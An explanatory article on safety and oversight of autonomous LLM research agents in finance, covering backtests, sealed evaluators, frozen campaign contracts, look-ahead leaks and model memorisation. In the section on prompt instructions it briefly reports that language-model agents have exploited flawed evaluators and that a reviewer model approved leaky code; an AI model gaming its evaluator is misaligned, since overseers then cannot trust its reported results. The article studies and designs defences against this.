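# Safety and oversight of autonomous research agents in finance

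## How a self-directed research agent in finance works

A self-directed research agent in finance is a software system, built on a large language model, that searches for ways to predict the returns of stocks and other assets. The agent proposes a hypothesis, turns it into a formula, tests the formula on past market data, stores the result and uses the stored results to choose what to test next. One pass through this loop, from hypothesis to stored result, is called an iteration. People design the system and may read its output, but they make no decisions inside the loop.

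Quantitative investors have tested trading ideas by computer for decades, but until recently people supplied the ideas and decided which results to believe. Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026), in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, count at least a dozen systems from the past two years that run the cycle of hypothesis, code, backtest and refinement by themselves. The people who run, approve or audit such a system have to judge its findings even though no colleague proposed the ideas or watched the tests.

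### Factors, backtests and data windows

A factor is a formula that scores assets to predict which will earn higher returns. For example, a factor might score each stock by how much its trading volume rose since the previous day. To test whether the scores predict returns, a researcher runs a backtest, a simulation of how a trading rule would have performed on past data. A backtest of the volume factor might go through 2010 to 2019 day by day, buy the tenth of stocks with the highest scores, sell short the tenth with the lowest (borrow the shares and sell them, which makes money if the price falls), and add up the gains and losses.

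The usual summary of a backtest is its Sharpe ratio, which is the average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by the annualized volatility of the returns. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by 8% a year with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The information coefficient, or IC, measures the quality of a factor's scores rather than the profit from trading on them. It is the correlation between the scores on one date and later returns, usually computed on ranks. A factor that ranked every stock in exactly the right order would have an IC of 1, and one whose ranking was unrelated to later returns would have an IC of about 0.

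A formula can fit past data by chance, so careful researchers divide historical data into three windows. They search for formulas in the discovery window, check a shortlist on the validation window, and leave the holdout window unused until a final test. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an open-source research agent and about two dozen campaigns run with it. For one group of option strategies, the discovery window ran from 19 January 2024 to 5 August 2025, the validation window from 6 August 2025 to 5 February 2026, and the holdout window from then to 10 August 2026.

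None of this helps if a test uses information that was not available on the date being simulated. This is called look-ahead, and it happens, for example, when a backtest buys a stock on Monday because of earnings that the company announced on Tuesday.

### What counts as a research agent

Pan and colleagues define the class by what people do not do. Agents based on language models must carry out at least one full cycle of hypothesis, formalisation and evaluation on market data, and no human may perform any of those three steps. Across the systems they survey, they find the same five building blocks:

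1. Hypothesis. A language model proposes a mechanism, such as a reason why heavy trading might precede higher returns. Drawing new parameter values at random does not qualify.
2. Formalisation. The idea becomes something checkable. For a factor, that means code.
3. Execution. The system runs the code on historical or live data.
4. Gate. A condition decides which candidates survive. It may be a statistical test or a separate language model acting as critic.
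5. Memory. Stored results, lessons and accepted factors shape the later proposals.

Memory is common, but this definition doesn't require it, since a single complete cycle qualifies. Pan and colleagues put more weight on separating the blocks that generate from the block that evaluates. If one component both generates a factor and rates it, the rating is not an independent check, and an auditor can learn very little from it.

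Several similar systems are not self-directed research agents. With a copilot, a person has the idea and the language model codes and tests it. With a machine-learning model that predicts returns, a researcher chooses the inputs, the range of hypotheses the model can express and the standard for accepting its results, even if the model is far more complex than any factor.

A trading bot is harder to distinguish from a research agent, because it can also use a language model, a memory and a feedback loop, and Pan and colleagues count some trading systems as agentic research in their wider sense of the term. The practical difference is the output. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that produce orders, position changes or portfolio allocations. A research agent produces a finding, which moves no money until someone decides to promote it, meaning to let it leave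 the loop and enter a portfolio. That decision is a natural place for control that a trading bot does not have.

### One factor through the loop

Huang and Fan (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, built a complete system of this kind for US stocks. They used daily records from January 2004 to December 2024, which came to about 16.5 million observations after they removed shares priced below $5 and companies with less than a year of trading history. The agent searches on data through 2020, and Huang and Fan keep 2021 to 2024 for testing. One of the factors, flow shock, is simple enough to follow through the whole cycle.

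The agent starts with ten inputs, including price, trading volume, volume growth and recent volatility, and a fixed set of operations such as lags, moving averages and ranks. It combines these into a formula and gives an economic reason for it. The formula for flow shock ranks all stocks each day by the growth in their trading volume since the day before. The agent's reason is that a burst of demand or attention can move a price before the market has fully absorbed the cause.

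Ordinary deterministic code takes over from the language model at this point. It computes the score of every stock on every day, caps extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and rescales the scores within each day using that day's figures only. An evaluator then applies the same measurements to every candidate. For each day t it computes

IC(t) = correlation between rank(score on day t) and rank(return on day t+1)

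and over T days it forms the statistic

t-statistic = mean of IC / (standard deviation of IC / √T)

which is large when the daily correlations are positive on average, steady and numerous. The evaluator also builds a portfolio that buys high-scoring stocks and shorts low-scoring ones, and computes its Sharpe ratio.

The gate compares the two numbers with thresholds that Huang and Fan set before the search. A candidate enters the library of accepted factors if both numbers reach their thresholds. The system discards a candidate if its t-statistic falls below a second, lower threshold, and holds anything in between for another look. Huang and Fan require a t-statistic above 3.0, rather than the customary 2.0, because a large search will turn up factors that look good by chance.

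The system then updates its memory by writing the formula, its scores and the gate's result to a log, which the language model reads to revise its search policy. Some of the next candidates are variants of formulas that passed, and others are meant to come from different families of signals. This may not spread the search well. Eleven of the twelve factors in the final library concern trading volume or turnover, with names like smoothed flow shock, lagged flow pressure and flow acceleration, although volume accounts for only three of the ten inputs.

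A version of flow shock with capped outliers performed well in the test years, with the top tenth of stocks beating the bottom tenth by 16.3% a year. Its average IC was 0.0068. A correlation that small can be profitable only because the portfolio spreads over thousands of stocks and trades every day. Other accepted factors did worse. For five of the twelve, this gap in returns had a t-statistic below 2, and lagged flow pressure lost a little money.

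Huang and Fan then combined the twelve factors into one score. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.11 before costs for the resulting portfolio. A later revision gives 2.75, with an annual return of 54.81%. These results are self-reported and do not establish what agents can earn. Both versions use the same four test years, so Huang and Fan made any changes after seeing how the earlier version performed in those years. The revision also gives the portfolio's cumulative return before costs over those years as 465% in one place and about 139% in another, without explaining the difference.

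Trading costs also reduce performance considerably. The portfolio trades slightly more than its own value every day. Huang and Fan find that an assumed cost of 3 basis points (0.03%) per dollar traded lowers the Sharpe ratio from about 2.7 to 2.2. By simple arithmetic, that cost reduces the return by about 8 percentage points a year, and each additional 3 basis points would reduce it by about the same amount.

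Pan and colleagues rebuilt the system and ran it on two other sets of US stock data. The average factor it accepted had a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 on one and 0.11 on the other, before costs. The twelve single factors in Huang and Fan's table average about 1.4. This is not a failed replication, because Pan and colleagues used monthly rather than daily data and had to reconstruct the system from the text, as Huang and Fan released no code. But so far, only the agent's designers have obtained the high figures, and only on one dataset.

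The related literature on trading agents warrants similar caution. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues found with a closed-loop evaluation, only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, and only 47 reported transaction costs.

### Why the same loop is riskier in finance

A simple example of a self-directed research loop comes from machine learning. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent improve the training of a language model. According to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, the agent edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, checks the validation loss, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process all night. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. The website vibecodehq reports that in a run of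 roughly 48 hours, the agent found about 20 changes that lowered the loss, all of which also worked in a model twice as deep.

Finance lacks that last check. Anyone who doubts an improvement in a training recipe can run it again with different random numbers, on new text or in a larger model, but a stock market has only one history. Researchers can divide that history in different ways, or rerun the whole agent as if it were working at earlier dates, as Pan and colleagues propose, but they cannot observe a second 2008 or 2020. Return patterns also tend to weaken once investors know about them, whereas a better training recipe keeps working when others adopt it.

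Backtests are very noisy. If a trading rule's true Sharpe ratio is zero, a backtest over T years will typically miss that value by about 1/√T. The error is 0.5 over four years and about 1.4 over six months, so roughly one worthless rule in six will show a Sharpe ratio above 1.4 in a six-month test. A loop that keeps whatever improves the score accumulates these lucky results, and the more rules it tries, the better the best one looks. Statistical corrections for the number of trials exist, but they depend on an honest count. A trial is one evaluation of one distinct candidate on data, whether or not anyone reports it.

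Zhang argues that in trading, a backtest that "improves the metric" is by default the result of an error: a fit to noise, look-ahead, the luck of many comparisons, missing costs, or a general market rise mistaken for a strategy. One of his campaigns shows how convincing such a result can be. In its thirteenth run, the language model produced a rule for selling insurance against a fall in QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule used options that expire the same day and traded only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when the premium was high enough. It passed every gate in the discovery and validation windows.

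| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Outcome | passed | passed | rejected |

The rule still made money in the holdout window and passed eight of its nine gates there, but profit per trade fell by about 90% and the rule lost money in one half of the window. Six months of data cannot prove that the rule is worthless, because the figure of 0.26 is as noisy as the 3.34 before it. The case does show that an autoresearch-style loop, which keeps whatever scores well on validation, would have readily accepted the rule.

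A general rise in the market can also lead a loop to select rules with no predictive value. Zhang ran a grid of 232 simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds, and four passed the discovery gates. All four used the same feature, but some bought after a 20-day decline and others after a 20-day rise. Because opposite conditions both made money, the condition carried no information, and the rules had profited from owning the funds while prices went up. The three that reached validation failed every performance gate. Across all of Zhang's campaigns, two results met the standards he had set for them in advance.

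Autoresearch could in principle fit its one validation set by chance too, but the risk is greater in finance. A false improvement is also harder to expose there than in machine learning, because the decisive test may be several months of waiting or a financial loss.

### Who uses such agents, and for what

Investment firms disclose little about this work, and they say more about how their agents operate than about what the agents have earned. In October 2026, Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which draws on a report by Business Insider, described AI versions of some Citadel investment teams that can do independent research. Citadel confines its agents to designated environments. It also encourages the teams that analyse individual companies to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare meetings, not to form investment theses independently.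 Bridgewater is extending the work of its AIA Labs across the firm, though one of its partners called the security and operational risks of autonomous agents an unresolved challenge. Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to rely too heavily on AI output.

Smaller firms are taking automation further. The New York start-up KelAI has raised $5 million to run the entire research loop autonomously for hedge funds and already has signals live with an institutional investor, according to AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026). In China, the founder of a $4 billion quantitative fund is developing an operating system for AI agents, according to Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents* (November 2026).

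The most detailed account, *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes Bracket22, a firm made up of its founder, Brian Kelly, and four agents. One agent tests quantitative strategies over the weekend, another reads technical signals, a third challenges the investment case, and a fourth gathers the results and brings disagreements to Kelly, who makes the final decision. He trades only his own money. He estimates that the agents and their computing cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for the staff and offices of his previous fund. He has published no returns, so outsiders can assess only the savings.

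Kelly and the larger firms that have spoken publicly say people are still responsible for investment judgement. That is somewhat reassuring, but we learn little from it about how much of the underlying work those people see.

### Three risks

The most obvious danger is losing human review. Kelly makes the decisions, but he bases them on material that one agent has collected from the others, and 华尔街见闻 points out that agents with similar models and data may share the same blind spot even when they work in isolation. A reviewer who reads ten finished findings learns nothing about the several hundred candidates they were chosen from unless the system shows him those too.

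Errors also compound, because the agent's memory carries a lucky factor or a fault in the data into its next proposals. When Pan and colleagues had their version of Huang and Fan's system propose 300 candidates, it accepted about 96 of them on one dataset. On average, each accepted factor had a correlation of 0.90 with some other accepted factor or with one already in the reference set. When factors are this similar, one mistake can produce dozens of results that appear to confirm each other.

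The work may also become impossible to reconstruct. When Zhang went to open the holdout window for the QQQ rule, he found that the system had saved the campaign's exact specification to a temporary location and the file was gone. He rebuilt the specification and checked it against values recorded in earlier stages. The discovery Sharpe ratio agreed to six decimal places, and the dataset's digital fingerprint matched. He read the holdout only after these checks. Without the stored values, he could not have known which rule he was testing.

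## Fixing the rules the agent cannot change

Anyone who can change the rules of a test after seeing the result can turn a failure into a pass, for example by choosing a more favorable test period, assuming lower trading costs or lowering the passing threshold. A human researcher might do this a few times in a project, but a research agent could do it on every iteration. Operators therefore fix the rules before the first iteration and keep them in a sealed evaluator, a set of scoring code, data splits and cost assumptions that the agent can use but cannot change.

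### What to freeze before the first iteration

A campaign is a series of trials under one set of rules, and a campaign contract is the file that records those rules. A workable contract covers at least:

- the data, including the version of the dataset, the assets, and the dates on which the discovery, validation and holdout windows start and end
- the labels, meaning the returns that a candidate has to predict, such as the return from one day's close to the next
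- the trading costs, with a higher figure for a stress test
- the gates, with their thresholds and the minimum number of trades
- the trial budget and the rule for stopping
- the version of the scoring code.

*TRIZᵃ* (2026), which covers self-improving agents in general, adds some details that are easy to forget, such as random seeds and the treatment of missing data. Labels matter as much as dates, because an agent that can choose between one-day and ten-day returns has two chances to find a pattern with each formula.

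Trading costs should be measured before they are frozen, so that a guess doesn't become permanent. Zhang rejected two candidates because they failed when an assumed cost was doubled, though nobody had measured that cost. He also used up one holdout window before checking the cost assumption behind it. His rule now is to measure the cost of entering a trade before opening any holdout.

Near misses make it tempting to loosen a gate. Zhang tested five versions of an options trade on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The best version met every condition except one, a lower bound on its average weekly result. It missed that condition by 0.0135% of the distance between the two options' strike prices (the prices at which they begin to pay out). Zhang left the gate unchanged. When he repeated the test on the Nasdaq fund QQQ, the trade failed the same condition by a similar margin.

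To detect changes, Zhang's software computes a hash of the contract before it evaluates the first proposal. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file. The software will not continue an unfinished campaign under a changed contract. But a hash cannot restore a missing file, as Zhang found when he lost the specification for the QQQ rule, so the software now stores the contract with the record of trials.

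A written contract also gives reviewers something to compare the work with. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, planted eight faults in packages of research output and showed the packages to 18 language-model judges. At least 16 judges flagged each fault that appeared as a contradiction or a visible gap, such as unequal budgets for the methods being compared. Only two flagged a study that had never declared how it split its data, and only one flagged a missing file of results. The judges could not know what the approved plan required. A simple program that had the plan caught all eight faults, but the comparison favours the program, which was also given the kind of fault to check for in each case.

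### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enough

The easiest way to impose these rules is to write them into the agent's prompt, such as by telling it not to use future data, not to edit the evaluator, and to stop after 50 trials. A prompt influences the code that a language model writes, but it does not limit what that code can access when it runs. If the code can access tomorrow's prices, a single mistake by the model can bring them into the test. For this reason, Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calls an instruction to avoid look-ahead a weak guardrail. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) both report that language-model agents have also exploited flawed evaluators.

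In *Auto-Alpha*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe their factor-research agent from the AI company StepFun. Its limits on editing the evaluator are partly prompt instructions, which they acknowledge "should not be mistaken for a security sandbox". Its iteration budget is also a prompt instruction and does not strictly cap the number of backtests, so an auditor could not use it as a count of trials.

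*Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), which applies a research loop to mobile networks, enforces similar rules in code. The agent may edit only one file, which holds the model and its training procedure. The evaluator is in another file, and the system verifies that file's hash at every iteration. If the agent's program breaks a rule, for instance by taking more than ten seconds to produce its answers, the evaluator raises an error instead of returning a score, so the agent has no result to keep.

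This protects the scoring code, but in finance the fault is often in the candidate factor. An unaltered evaluator will still give an excellent score to a factor that uses future information. Guo and colleagues ran into this with an early version of AQuA, in which one agent wrote code and a second agent reviewed it for look-ahead. The first agent proposed a measure of how much of the day's trading had already happened at each minute, and the reviewer approved it. But the code divided by the volume of the whole day, which nobody knows until the market closes. The error was discovered because the scores were far higher than those of similar measures and did not hold up on a new split of the data. Guo and colleagues concluded that two language models can share a blind spot, and they stopped letting the agent write code.

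### AQuA's sealed sandbox

The current AQuA consists of two separate systems. One searches for factors in cryptocurrency markets, and the other designs machine-learning models that predict the returns of US stocks. In the factor system, a manager agent reads the results of earlier runs and assigns tasks to six specialist agents. They load the data, look for notable market events, propose factors, evaluate them, simulate trading and record the outcome. Every handoff between specialists goes through the manager, which makes a run easier to audit.

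Both systems use the same arrangement, which Guo and colleagues express as a formula:

score = V(C(θ); S), with θ in Θ and S = (D, F, L, V)

Here θ is a specification, the only thing the agent produces, and Θ is the limited space it must choose from. C turns the specification into a working factor or model, and V, the evaluator, returns the score. S is the sealed part, which people write before the first iteration: the data splits D, the feature definitions F, the labels L and the evaluator itself. They define Θ so that no specification in it can alter any part of S. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the agent obeying a rule against editing the evaluator.

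In the factor system, a specification is a formula made from a list of approved operations, such as

rank(corr(return, volume, 20)) − rank(std(return, 20))

This gives an asset a high score if its daily returns and trading volume have moved together over the past 20 days and its returns have been steady. Every operation over time looks only backwards, and every comparison between assets uses only the current moment, so no formula the agent builds from them can look ahead. The list has no operation that computes a full day's total at midday, so the agent could not repeat the earlier error.

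In the model system, the agent submits a change to a configuration file. It can choose a different network component or training method, but it can only refer to the features, labels and evaluator by name. It also selects a data split from a frozen set. An operator copying this design should put only one split in the set for each campaign. Otherwise, the agent can pick the split on which its model looks best.

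The seal does not correct mistakes by the people who made it. If an approved operation is faulty, or the timestamps in the source data are wrong, every formula that relies on them is affected. The seal also does not restrict the operator. AQuA returns only validation scores to the agent during a search, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that someone with direct access to the data could look at the final test window, and they treat its isolation as something to audit.

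The rules can also permit poor practice. AQuA's factor agent has to state in advance whether a high score should predict higher or lower returns, but the system then backtests both directions and keeps the cleaner result. This gives each factor two chances to pass and makes the stated prediction a much weaker test.

The model system's stock strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 from 2021 to 2025 at a cost of 2 basis points, or about 2.0 when Guo and colleagues chose every setting from past data alone. They have no matching run without the seal, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the seal contributed.

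### Three ways to submit a candidate

The form in which an agent submits its ideas determines what can go wrong and what it can discover. Three other designs give the agent progressively more freedom.

Zhang's agent makes each proposal declaratively, by filling in a form with exactly two fields, a hypothesis and a rationale. The form is written in JSON, a common format for structured data. The hypothesis gives a time of day to enter the trade, a condition on earlier prices and one of two permitted types of options trade. Trusted code interprets the form, so the agent runs no code of its own and does not need a sandbox, or isolated environment. An earlier version of the agent returned a Python program, which Zhang had to run in a sandbox that withheld passwords and blocked access to other software. The program could still express things that the evaluator did not anticipate.

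Forms do not help if the approved vocabulary is faulty. In Zhang's campaign on hourly bitcoin prediction markets, the only one of 138 hypotheses to pass used trading volume from the same period it was meant to predict. A form would have allowed this hypothesis if the approved vocabulary had included that measure.

The main drawback of forms is that they narrow the agent's search. As Zhang describes it, the current form has no term for the day of the week, so the agent could not use it to propose the Monday-and-Tuesday rule for QQQ options. That rule failed, but the form would also exclude a good weekday rule. Someone has to extend the trusted code before the agent can test a new kind of idea.

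Gencay's agent builds a strategy step by step with registered tools. One tool adds a feature, such as momentum over 252 trading days, another combines features, and another decides how to turn the scores into a portfolio. The system immediately checks each call against a registry of approved features and parameters. If a call is invalid, the agent receives an error message and can try again. None of the features available to the agent has look-ahead. Gencay planted a look-ahead feature as an experiment and it passed the statistical tests, so such tests cannot replace this safeguard.

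The agent made 99 valid proposals out of 100 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 80 out of 100 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In a comparison run, the model wrote complete proposals in JSON without any checks, and all 60 had invalid feature names or parameters. Gencay attributes the difference to the checks on each call and to a catalogue that lists the exact parameters of every feature. A system based on forms could offer both, so the result is not evidence against forms in general. Validity also means only that the system can run a proposal, and none of the strategies the agent found passed Gencay's tests for luck.

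The agent in these runs could use only features based on prices and trading volume, which ruled out any pattern in company accounts. The registry can grow, however. Gencay also wanted to test a human trading system that had to track open positions, which the existing components could not do. After adding a component for this, Gencay could express the whole system as 84 connected steps.

SEADS, an agent by Pan and colleagues, writes each factor as Python code. A separate program checks the text of the code for seven kinds of suspicious operation, such as reading the returns that the factor is supposed to predict. It also checks that every data column the code reads is on an approved list. The code runs in a sandbox that contains only the columns it needs. If the code fails a check, a language model gets up to two attempts to repair it.

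This lets the agent combine about 400 company characteristics in ways that nobody registered in advance. But a static check, which inspects code without running it, finds only the patterns on its list. Pan and colleagues say their check may also reject some safe formulas. They did not run SEADS without the check, so we don't know how many real errors it prevents.

A static check also cannot show that the code does what the agent claims. SEADS checks this with a separate call to the same language model that writes the factors, with mixed results. The model once rejected a sound formula, citing a line of code that did not exist. The system also accepted a formula that supposedly combined two variables, although one of them cancelled out. The model must now write out what each line computes before giving its verdict, and quote the code if it reports look-ahead.

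### The case for freer code

Cai and colleagues start their agent with ideas from investment research reports and let it write code without a fixed grammar for formulas. One factor identifies companies that are generating more sales from their assets while getting little attention from investors. To compute it, the agent had to derive quarterly revenue from year-to-date accounts, use only figures that companies had already published, and adjust trading activity for company size. Neither Zhang's form nor the features of Gencay's agent could express this factor.

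After the initial stage based on reports, the agent produced 420 implementations, of which 62 survived selection. For 19 of these, surviving meant only passing numerical screens. The output was varied. The library that Cai and colleagues evaluated included 43 factors from this later stage, and 26 of them drew on company fundamentals, compared with one of the 32 from the report-based stage.

It is less clear that the freedom produced better factors. Cai and colleagues selected and evaluated the library on overlapping periods and had no restricted agent for comparison. The agent wrote six versions of the neglected-company factor, raising its Sharpe ratio after costs from 3.19 to 3.61. It tested all six on the same years, so part of that gain may be luck.

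Outside finance, *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) directly measured how much a restricted programming language reduces performance on the visual puzzles in the ARC benchmark. When a language model only wrote programs, unrestricted Python solved more puzzles than a small specialised vocabulary in all 15 comparisons, by between 1.7 and 12.2 puzzles. Programs in the specialised vocabulary were easier to recombine, and the gap nearly closed when the system also improved programs by mutating and recombining them, with Python solving 60.3 puzzles and the specialised vocabulary 58.4.

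Free code probably has a smaller advantage in finance than these figures suggest. A puzzle has a right answer, and a program that reaches it by an unusual route is still correct. But a richer language also allows more formulas that fit past market data by chance.

*AlphaSchema* (2026) takes a middle course, in which the system selects a structured plan that sets out the trading logic and a coding agent chooses the operations and parameters. The code then has to pass checks for validity, numerical stability and look-ahead bias. If it fails, the agent gets one attempt to repair it, and if the repair fails, the plan receives a reward of zero. A drawback is that the search will tend to avoid ideas that are hard to code, whether or not they predict returns.

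Loosening restrictions on the code is easiest to justify when the evaluator runs separately and gives the code only the data available on each simulated date. The code can then perform any calculation, because it has no access to future data. This makes the backtest slower, because the evaluator has to run the code again for every date.

### A proposal and its refusal

The following proposal is invented, but it follows the structure of Zhang's form and his grounds for refusal.

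```
hypothesis
  schema version   3
  entry time       10:30
  condition        return since the open is below -0.6%
  trade            put credit spread, 5 points wide,
                   starting 5 points below the current price
rationale
  Early selling tends to go too far, and prices recover by the close.
```

In a put credit spread, a trader sells insurance against a fall in price and buys cheaper insurance against a larger fall, which limits the possible loss. Suppose the agent has already tested the same trade with a threshold of -0.5%.

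| Check | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Valid JSON with exactly two fields | Pass |
| Vocabulary | The condition and the trade are both on the approved list | Pass |
| Timing | 10:30 is on the five-minute grid, and the condition uses only earlier prices | Pass |
| Ranges | The width and the distance from the current price are within the limits | Pass |
| Novelty | Only the threshold differs from an earlier trial | Refuse |

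The system records the proposal as a near-duplicate and does not run a backtest, so the agent uses none of its trial budget. A backtest would have shown which threshold fitted the past better, and repeated tuning of this kind is a common source of lucky results. The refusal could be a mistake, since -0.6% might be the better threshold, but refusing near-duplicates means that a budget of 50 trials is spent on 50 distinct ideas.

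The form has no field for anything the contract fixes, such as trading costs. If the agent had added a third field with its own estimate of those costs, the proposal would have failed the first check.

### Changing a frozen rule

Some frozen rules turn out to be inadequate. Zhang's gates once passed an overnight options trade on the S&P 500 with a weekly Sharpe ratio of 2.27 in validation, although 56% of the profit came from the movement of the index itself. For trades of this type, he now removes the effect of the market's movement and tests what remains. Keeping the old gates would make little sense, but an operator should not apply new ones selectively to results that are already known. Zhang therefore treats any change to the contract as the start of a new campaign.

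*EvoQuantLab* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. The system searches in cycles, each under a frozen set of rules. After each cycle, an automated review looks for signs of overfitting and proposes limited changes to the rules, which apply only to the next cycle. Finished results keep their original scores. In a ten-week cryptocurrency test, removing the review lowered the information ratio, a relative of the Sharpe ratio, from 3.71 to 0.75. This is weak evidence that the review helps, because chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 2.3 over such a short period. All the cycles also use the same development data, and the rules can gradually fit that data just as a factor can.

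In Waks and Glocker's design, an agent may draft a change, but a person has to approve it through a separate, authenticated channel, and a "yes" in the chat does not count. The contract can also specify in advance which adjustments are allowed during a campaign, such as retries after a crash or conditions for stopping early. Anything else requires a formal amendment or becomes an exploratory branch, whose findings carry less weight. Waks and Glocker have so far implemented only part of this design.

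An operator who needs to change a frozen rule can proceed as follows:

1. Close the current campaign and keep all its results, including the failures, under the old contract. Do not rescore them.
2. Write down the change, the reason for it and which results the person proposing it had already seen.
3. Have a named person approve the change outside any channel that the agent can use.
4. Store the new contract with its own hash, then start a new campaign. Candidates from the old campaign have to enter again as new trials.
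5. Check which data nobody has used yet. A holdout window that the old campaign opened remains used, and earlier trials on the same data still count when correcting for luck. If no unused data are left, treat the new campaign as exploratory until enough new data arrive.

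## Keeping future information out of the tests

Look-ahead can enter a backtest even when the evaluator is sealed. It can come from the data, for example when a file gives an earnings report the wrong date, or from the language model, which may have been trained on text about the test period.

### Leaks through the data

Most data leaks are bookkeeping errors. Four kinds are common:

- Misaligned timestamps. A file may assign a headline published at 6 p.m. to that day's trading, although the market had already closed.
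- Revised figures. Governments revise growth and employment statistics, and companies restate their accounts. A database that keeps only the latest version feeds the backtest numbers that nobody had at the time.
- Today's index members. A test on the current members of an index leaves out companies that failed and includes those that grew enough to join.
- Normalisation over the full sample. If a researcher rescales a variable by its average for 2010 to 2024, its value in 2010 partly reflects the 14 years that followed.

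An agent's news searches can also let future information into the tests by returning articles written after the simulated date. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) recommends searching only sources that record when each document appeared. If a language model screens the documents, the same date limits should apply to that model.

Pan and colleagues deal with timestamps by requiring every dataset to store returns the same way, with each month's row holding the return earned over the following month. They used to let each dataset set its own lag, but a single wrong setting silently corrupts every factor built on that dataset. Their check on the agent's code catches other leaks by rejecting operations that shift later rows to earlier dates, moving averages centred on the current date, and ranks or averages that cover all dates at once.

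Bias from index membership is harder to remove. Every 21 trading days, Gencay selects the 200 stocks with the highest trading volume over the previous 63 days. This rule uses no later information, but it draws from a current list of 453 stocks, including only eight that left the market during the sample period. Gencay argues that this flatters active strategies and so makes their rejection more convincing. The same bias would weaken a positive result. A list that includes all the failed companies requires commercial data.

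An operator can easily catch many coding errors that let in future information by computing the scores for a past date twice, first with the full dataset and then with everything after that date deleted. If the scores differ, the code has used later data. This test misses revised figures and wrong timestamps because the faulty value appears in both datasets. Handling those requires point-in-time data, which keep each version of a figure and the date it became available.

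### The planted oracle

Statistical tests can't be relied on to catch what these checks miss, since they did not catch a look-ahead feature that Gencay planted. The feature, which he calls an oracle, contains the next day's return. The table compares a strategy built on the oracle with strategies that use no future information, all after trading costs. The last column is the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, a probability that the result reflects more than luck, adjusted for the number of trials. Gencay requires at least 0.95.

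| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted oracle | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Holding all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Momentum, without look-ahead | -0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Random weights | 0.06 | -0.09 | 0.46 |

The oracle also passed a test for backtest overfitting, which estimates how often the best candidate in a search performs worse than the median candidate on data not used to select it.

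These tests fail because they are designed to check whether a worthless rule could have scored this well by chance, given how many rules the agent tried. The oracle's score isn't due to chance. It predicts returns on every day in the dataset because the dataset contains the answers. A longer sample only makes the result look more certain. A holdout window doesn't help either, since it comes from the same faulty data, and the oracle did better in the later period. The tests use only a series of returns, which doesn't show when the information behind each trade became available.

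Gencay describes the oracle as intentionally extreme, and suggests that a reviewer who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio should suspect a leak rather than credit the strategy. Smaller leaks are harder to spot. By a rough calculation, if the leak affected only one trading day in twenty and the strategy earned nothing on the other days, its Sharpe ratio would be about 1.6, which most reviewers would not find suspicious.

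### Why a search tends to select leaks

Future information entered a test by accident in Zhang's bitcoin campaign, which used contracts from Kalshi, an exchange for yes-or-no outcomes. Only one of 138 hypotheses passed, and it used volume from the window it was predicting. Zhang does not count the pass as a finding, and he now marks any hypothesis that uses information from inside the predicted window as descriptive, so it cannot serve as evidence.

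The only pass was an error, which is unsurprising because a hypothesis is much more likely to pass strict gates when its test leaks future information. If 1% of clean hypotheses pass and every leaky one does, two leaky hypotheses among 138 candidates are enough, on average, to outnumber the clean ones that pass. Stricter gates make this worse because they remove clean candidates and leave the leaky ones. An operator should therefore check the timing of every input to a candidate that passes, starting with the highest-scoring candidates.

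### What the language model remembers

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A researcher who backtested the model by giving it the original headline and asking whether the news was good would have counted its answer as a successful forecast.

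Gao and colleagues turned this question into a measure. The model may answer up, down or unknown, and its look-ahead propensity (LAP) is

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means that the model gives a definite answer without seeing any news. They then had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad, and estimated

next-day return = a × rating + b × LAP + c × (rating × LAP) + company and date effects

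If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better when the model appears to remember the outcome. Gao and colleagues found that a rating one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1.

The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, after the model's training data ended. That year, a one-step difference in rating corresponded to a 0.44 percentage point difference in returns, compared with an average of 0.21 in the earlier years. Memory had inflated the earlier results, but it did not explain all of the model's forecasting ability.

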